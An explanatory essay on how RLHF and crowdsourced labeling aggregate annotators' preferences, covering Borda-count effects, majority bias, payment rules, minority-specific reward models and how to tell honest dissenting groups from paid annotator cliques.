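Even when every label has equal weight, the most popular response may not get the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that is the average probability that a response beats another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

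With two responses, the Borda count favors the majority's choice, but with three or more, which of two responses scores higher can also depend on the others. Suppose 60 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and another 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other responses 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.70. The reward model will score B highest, although 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A. If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have scored highest.

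The Borda count can therefore help a minority whose favorite is an acceptable compromise, but it is also open to manipulation. If the 60 pretend to like B least, the counts become 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B, and their favorite, A, wins.

How much people care has little effect on the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and the other 20% each gain 10, mentioning the grant adds an average of 1.2 units per customer. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

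Better statistics would not solve this, because the low-income students would submit the same labels whether the information were worth 2 to them or 200. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, however many comparisons it has. Pooling the comparisons does recover that ranking when the differences between annotators behave like random error and are equally large for every response.

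Comparisons of two responses can also hide the existence of a minority. If half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. A developer who doesn't know which labels came from the same person can't tell these cases apart. Having annotators rank all three responses at once would reveal the two camps, because nobody would put B first. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that developers need such three-way preferences when annotators differ in ways the data don't record.

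### Evidence of majority bias

A larger crowd can correct a bias or make it worse. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, study gaps between groups of items, such as how much more often annotators mark posts in one dialect as toxic than posts in another. They prove that as the crowd grows, the gap in the majority's labels approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast, provided that enough annotators are competent on both groups of items. If the other annotators may be wrong every time, the share of competent ones must exceed

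1 / (1 + 2ε),

where ½ + ε is their minimum accuracy. That is 56% of the crowd if they are right at least 90% of the time, and 83% if they are right at least 60% of the time.

An ideal weighted vote needs much less, because it can reverse the labels of annotators who are usually wrong. But it requires each annotator's accuracy on each kind of item. The Dawid-Skene model estimates a single confusion matrix for each annotator, which it applies to all items. If most annotators misjudge posts in one dialect in the same way, the model will estimate their shared error as the correct label and give less weight to the annotators who read the posts correctly.

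In small crowds, majority voting can amplify a slight bias that all annotators share. Suppose all the posts are borderline, and each annotator independently marks 60% of posts in one dialect as toxic and 50% in the other. The gap is 10 percentage points for a single annotator, 18 for the majority of five and 35 for the majority of 25. Singer and colleagues describe majority voting in this situation as "a bias accumulator rather than a filter".

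Their remedy, FairCrowd, applies different thresholds to the two groups of items so that the gap stays below a chosen limit. It outperformed earlier methods on synthetic data and two crowdsourced datasets. But it equalizes how often the two groups of items get a given label, which is a different goal from giving every group of annotators its due influence. Equal rates would also be wrong if one group of posts really is more toxic.

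*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, nobody chose "normal", and the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

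The annotators in these disputes seem to have read the same content but set different thresholds for hate, which explains the disagreement better than carelessness does. They had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

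The researchers trained three classifiers, one on majority labels, one on the full split of labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three were right on 80% to 83% of the posts where annotators agreed, but on only 55% to 58% of the posts where they disagreed. When the majority-label classifier was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the classifier with separate outputs. The classifier with separate outputs was less overconfident but no more accurate, and averaging its 106 outputs may have let the majority outweigh the minority again.

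The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of harm to minorities than they appear. If the test labels are majority votes, a classifier that represented the minority well would have lower measured accuracy as a result. The researchers also didn't test reward models, and they present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

Some majorities may not reflect settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often answer without having a preference, as people do in opinion surveys. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes, but they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions and so didn't cancel out. Pooling then reduces the influence of people who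 have a real opinion by counting answers from people who don't.

When language models do the labeling, the majority can be wrong because the models share misconceptions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling models brought no consistent gain in truthfulness over a single answer across five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so voting often overruled a correct minority.

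Such errors could influence the beliefs of the people who label the next dataset. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a majority and a minority who learn from each other and from an AI system trained on their beliefs. Training weighted towards the majority adds to the influence the majority already has, and the distortion grows as the groups become more segregated. Giving the minority extra weight helps when segregation is moderate but can backfire when it is high. This is a theoretical result about beliefs, and nobody has yet tested it on annotators.

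### Who earns less

Payment rules can favor the majority too. Suppose the developer pays the same groups of 70 and 30 by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at $1 per point, pairs each annotator with a random peer, and shuffles the order of the responses. Two annotators from the same group agree on 82% of pairs, and two from different groups agree on 56%. On unrelated pairs, any two annotators agree half of the time.

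| Annotator | Average pay on pairs where the groups agree | On divided pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 32 cents | 13 cents | 24 cents |
| Honest minority member | 32 cents | −13 cents | 14 cents |
| Minority member who reports the majority's view | 32 cents | 13 cents | 24 cents |

Minority members earn about 40% less for equally careful work. They still earn more by reporting honestly than by clicking at random or reversing every label, unless the groups disagree on more than 71% of pairs. But those who can guess the majority's view would earn about 70% more by reporting it instead of their own.

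The lower pay can also change who does the work. If careful reading takes effort worth 20 cents per pair, it is worthwhile for the majority but not for the minority. Some minority members will then stop reading or leave, and the majority's share of the useful labels will rise above 70%. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes how annotators with insecure jobs put complying with the client ahead of giving honest opinions to avoid losing money.

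When annotators differ, no payment rule based only on their labels, with no other information about them, can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 proof of this by Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings. Suppose Ana finds a response acceptable and Cleo doesn't, but both know the pool well and expect 70% of the others to accept it. Payments depend only on the reports, so Ana and Cleo have the same expected payment for accepting the response and the same expected payment for rejecting it. The rule therefore can't make accepting pay more for Ana while making rejecting pay more for Cleo.

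Agarwal and colleagues get around this by learning about the annotators from their labels on many tasks. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Group annotators who label in similar ways.
2. For each combination of groups, estimate how often each pair of labels occurs together on the same task, and subtract how often it would occur by chance.
3. Pay an annotator when their label and their peer's label occur together more often than chance predicts for their two groups.

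Suppose some students grade essays accurately, some use only the grades A and E, and some give good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones. The mechanism might learn to reward an A from the second group when an accurate grader gives the same essay a B, or when a student in the third group gives it an E. Students then no longer need to match the majority's grade to be rewarded.

Grouping also makes the method practical. A pool of 1,000 annotators contains 499,500 pairs, but five groups form only 15, counting each group paired with itself. However, grouping weakens the guarantee, because annotators may gain a little by misreporting. The gain is at most the sum of two errors, one from treating the members of a group as identical and one from limited data. On eight real datasets with 10 to 766 annotators, the grouping error was small even with few groups. The researchers didn't measure the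 error from limited data, because too few annotators had labeled the same tasks.

This repair doesn't make pay equal. In the example of the 70 and the 30, labels from the two groups still match more often than chance, so a minority member would often be paired with a majority peer and earn less. Comparing annotators only with their own group would equalize pay at 32 cents, but it would also pay members of a clique for agreeing with each other. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee excludes that case by assuming that annotators base their reports only on their own judgments.

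Bayesian truth serum (BTS) rewards a minority whose size others underestimate and penalizes one whose size they overestimate. On a divided pair in the example, 34% of labels favor the minority's response, so choosing it earns an information score of +0.53 if the group predicted 20% and −0.28 if it predicted 45%. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no rule in the BTS tradition that handles annotators who differ in this way.

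### Giving the minority its own model

One way to repair aggregation is to look for groups of annotators before combining their labels. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does this with the Spectral Meta-Learner, a 2014 method that first computes the covariance between each pair of annotators' labels. It then gives each annotator a weight, chosen so that the products of the weights fit the covariance matrix as closely as possible (the weights form the matrix's leading eigenvector), and combines the labels by weighted vote.

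Chhan and colleagues simulated annotators who judged clips of a walking robot, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. In crowds of 7, 11 and 15, the weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote in about 90% of cases, usually by up to four percentage points.

The weights alone don't protect a minority. In the 70/30 example, each minority member would get a third of a majority member's weight, leaving the minority with 12.5% of the influence. That is twice its share under the Dawid-Skene weights but less than half of its 30% share of the pool. The method's advantage is that the weights can reveal that there are two groups.

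In one experiment, 11 simulated annotators judged a hopping robot by its forward speed and four judged it by the height of its jumps. While the robot was poorly trained, the two groups' weights had opposite signs, so the vote would have reversed the minority's labels. With 150 annotators, 40 of them in the minority, a standard clustering algorithm found both groups without being given the number of groups. Aggregating each group's labels separately then gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

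After more training, the robot moved fast and jumped high at the same time. The groups then agreed about which clips were better, and the algorithm found only one group. A developer could therefore miss a minority if the groups don't disagree about the responses in a batch. The method also requires every annotator to label every pair, and Chhan and colleagues haven't tested it on people. They leave open how a developer should use the minority's reward model.

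Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't require a record of who labeled what. Their distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is wide for a response that some annotators love and others hate, and narrow for one that everybody finds mediocre. The developer can then train the language model to avoid responses whose range includes very low scores.

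They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't indicate which instruction applied. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and how often it scored the more helpful response higher on ordinary prompts.

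| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, all labels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, all labels, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range nearly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with ordinary training on the same labels, but lowered helpfulness by two points. Using the distributional model's average score did worse than ordinary training, so the benefit came from caution about disputed responses. The model also helped to detect the problem, because the responses themselves explained a smaller share of the variation in scores with both instructions (0.41) than with one at a time (0.63 and 0.53).

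The hidden difference in this test was between two instructions rather than two groups of people. Chhan and colleagues object that such models may need a lot of data and restrictive assumptions about how scores are distributed. Caution also gives a small group near-veto power. The researchers used the lowest 1% of the range, so annotators who supply a few percent of the labels could in principle block a response by always rejecting it.

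A developer can also train a separate reward model for each annotator or group instead of a single compromise. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden variable for each person that captures their preferences. Chhan and colleagues put the data requirement at 7,500 comparisons per person, far more than most annotators supply. Park and colleagues reduce it by having everyone's reward model share features, so only a short list of weights differs from person to person. If each group gets its own language model, a clique can spoil only its own group's model, but the developer then has to decide which model each user should get.

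If there can be only one language model, the developer needs a rule for balancing the groups. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. If the groups of 70 and 30 care equally about a divided pair, the model should give each group's favorite half of the time. Half is more than the minority's share of the pool, and a group of five would get the same. Chhan and colleagues criticize such methods for requiring the developer to fix things like the number of groups in advance and for offering only one way to balance them. Annotators can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF by exaggerating their dislikes.

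### One set of labels, two explanations

All of these repairs require a decision about how much influence a distinct group deserves. The labels alone don't provide enough information to make it, because an honest minority and a clique can submit identical labels. Suppose a company pays 30 annotators to favor short answers on divided pairs, and they label the rest honestly and make independent mistakes 10% of the time. They are then exactly as likely to produce any given set of labels as 30 honest people who like short answers and make mistakes in the same way. Methods and payment rules that use only the labels must therefore treat both groups alike.

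| Method | Influence of the 30, whether honest or paid |
|---|---|
| Traganitis and Giannakis's method, if it merges the 30 into one vote | 1.4% |
| Dawid-Skene weights | 6% |
| Spectral weights | 12.5% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry training | 30% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, if both groups care equally | 50% |

The methods at the top of the table protect the developer if the 30 are a clique, while those at the bottom protect the 30 if they are honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the 30 earn 14 cents per pair whether they are colluding or honest, so any change that made collusion unprofitable would reduce honest dissenters' pay by the same amount.

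The 2014 paper on the spectral method proved that the method's weights can expose a "cartel", a small group that tries to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues use the same weights to find minorities worth protecting, and they redefine a cartel as a group whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's.

Real cliques are often easier to spot than this. If the members copy one shared label, they agree on 100% of pairs, while honest people with the same opinion agree on only 82% because they make separate mistakes. A careful clique can hide this difference by adding mistakes, but imitating honest people takes effort, since its members have to read and honestly label the 60% of pairs on which they have no agenda.

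A developer who can't tell an honest group from a clique might remove an honest group or follow a clique. If these errors are equally bad, the developer should remove a group only when it is more likely than not to be a clique. The developer has to estimate that probability from evidence other than the labels.

### Evidence from outside the labels

Repeated questions can separate an honest minority from annotators who guess, but not from a clique that follows a clear instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest varying the wording and order of the items, but annotators who misunderstand the task could pass these checks too. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can answer consistently.

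The content of the items can show what a group is voting about. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) fits a simple model to each annotator's safety labels, predicting them from which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in the text. When the annotators were language models, the fitted models predicted their labels with more than 80% accuracy and recovered differences that the researchers had planted. On human data, the fitted models helped distinguish between misunderstood instructions, vague policies and differences in values between demographic groups.

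A developer who suspects a clique could check which features explain the divided pairs. A group that favors short answers on every subject probably prefers brevity, while one that favors any answer mentioning a particular brand probably has another motive. This evidence is indirect, because some people sincerely like the brand, and a clique could choose an innocent-looking rule that serves its purpose.

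Records of how people joined and worked are better evidence of coordination. Thirty accounts that share a payment address, or that signed up on the same afternoon, are more suspicious than 30 that arrived separately over a year. Checking annotators' answers against trusted ones can also expose a clique that pushes a falsehood, but it doesn't help on matters of taste.

For those, the best check may be to have a fresh random sample from the population whose preferences the model should reflect label some of the divided pairs. If about 30% side with the minority, the view is real and the original pool represented it fairly. If only 5% do, the probability that honest random recruitment would have produced 30 such annotators in 100 is less than one in a trillion, so something other than chance brought them in.

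Activists who sincerely hold a view may all sign up for the same project. Their labels would be truthful, but together they would have far more influence than their share of the population justifies. Random recruitment limits them to that share, just as it limits a clique, and the developer doesn't have to judge anyone's sincerity.
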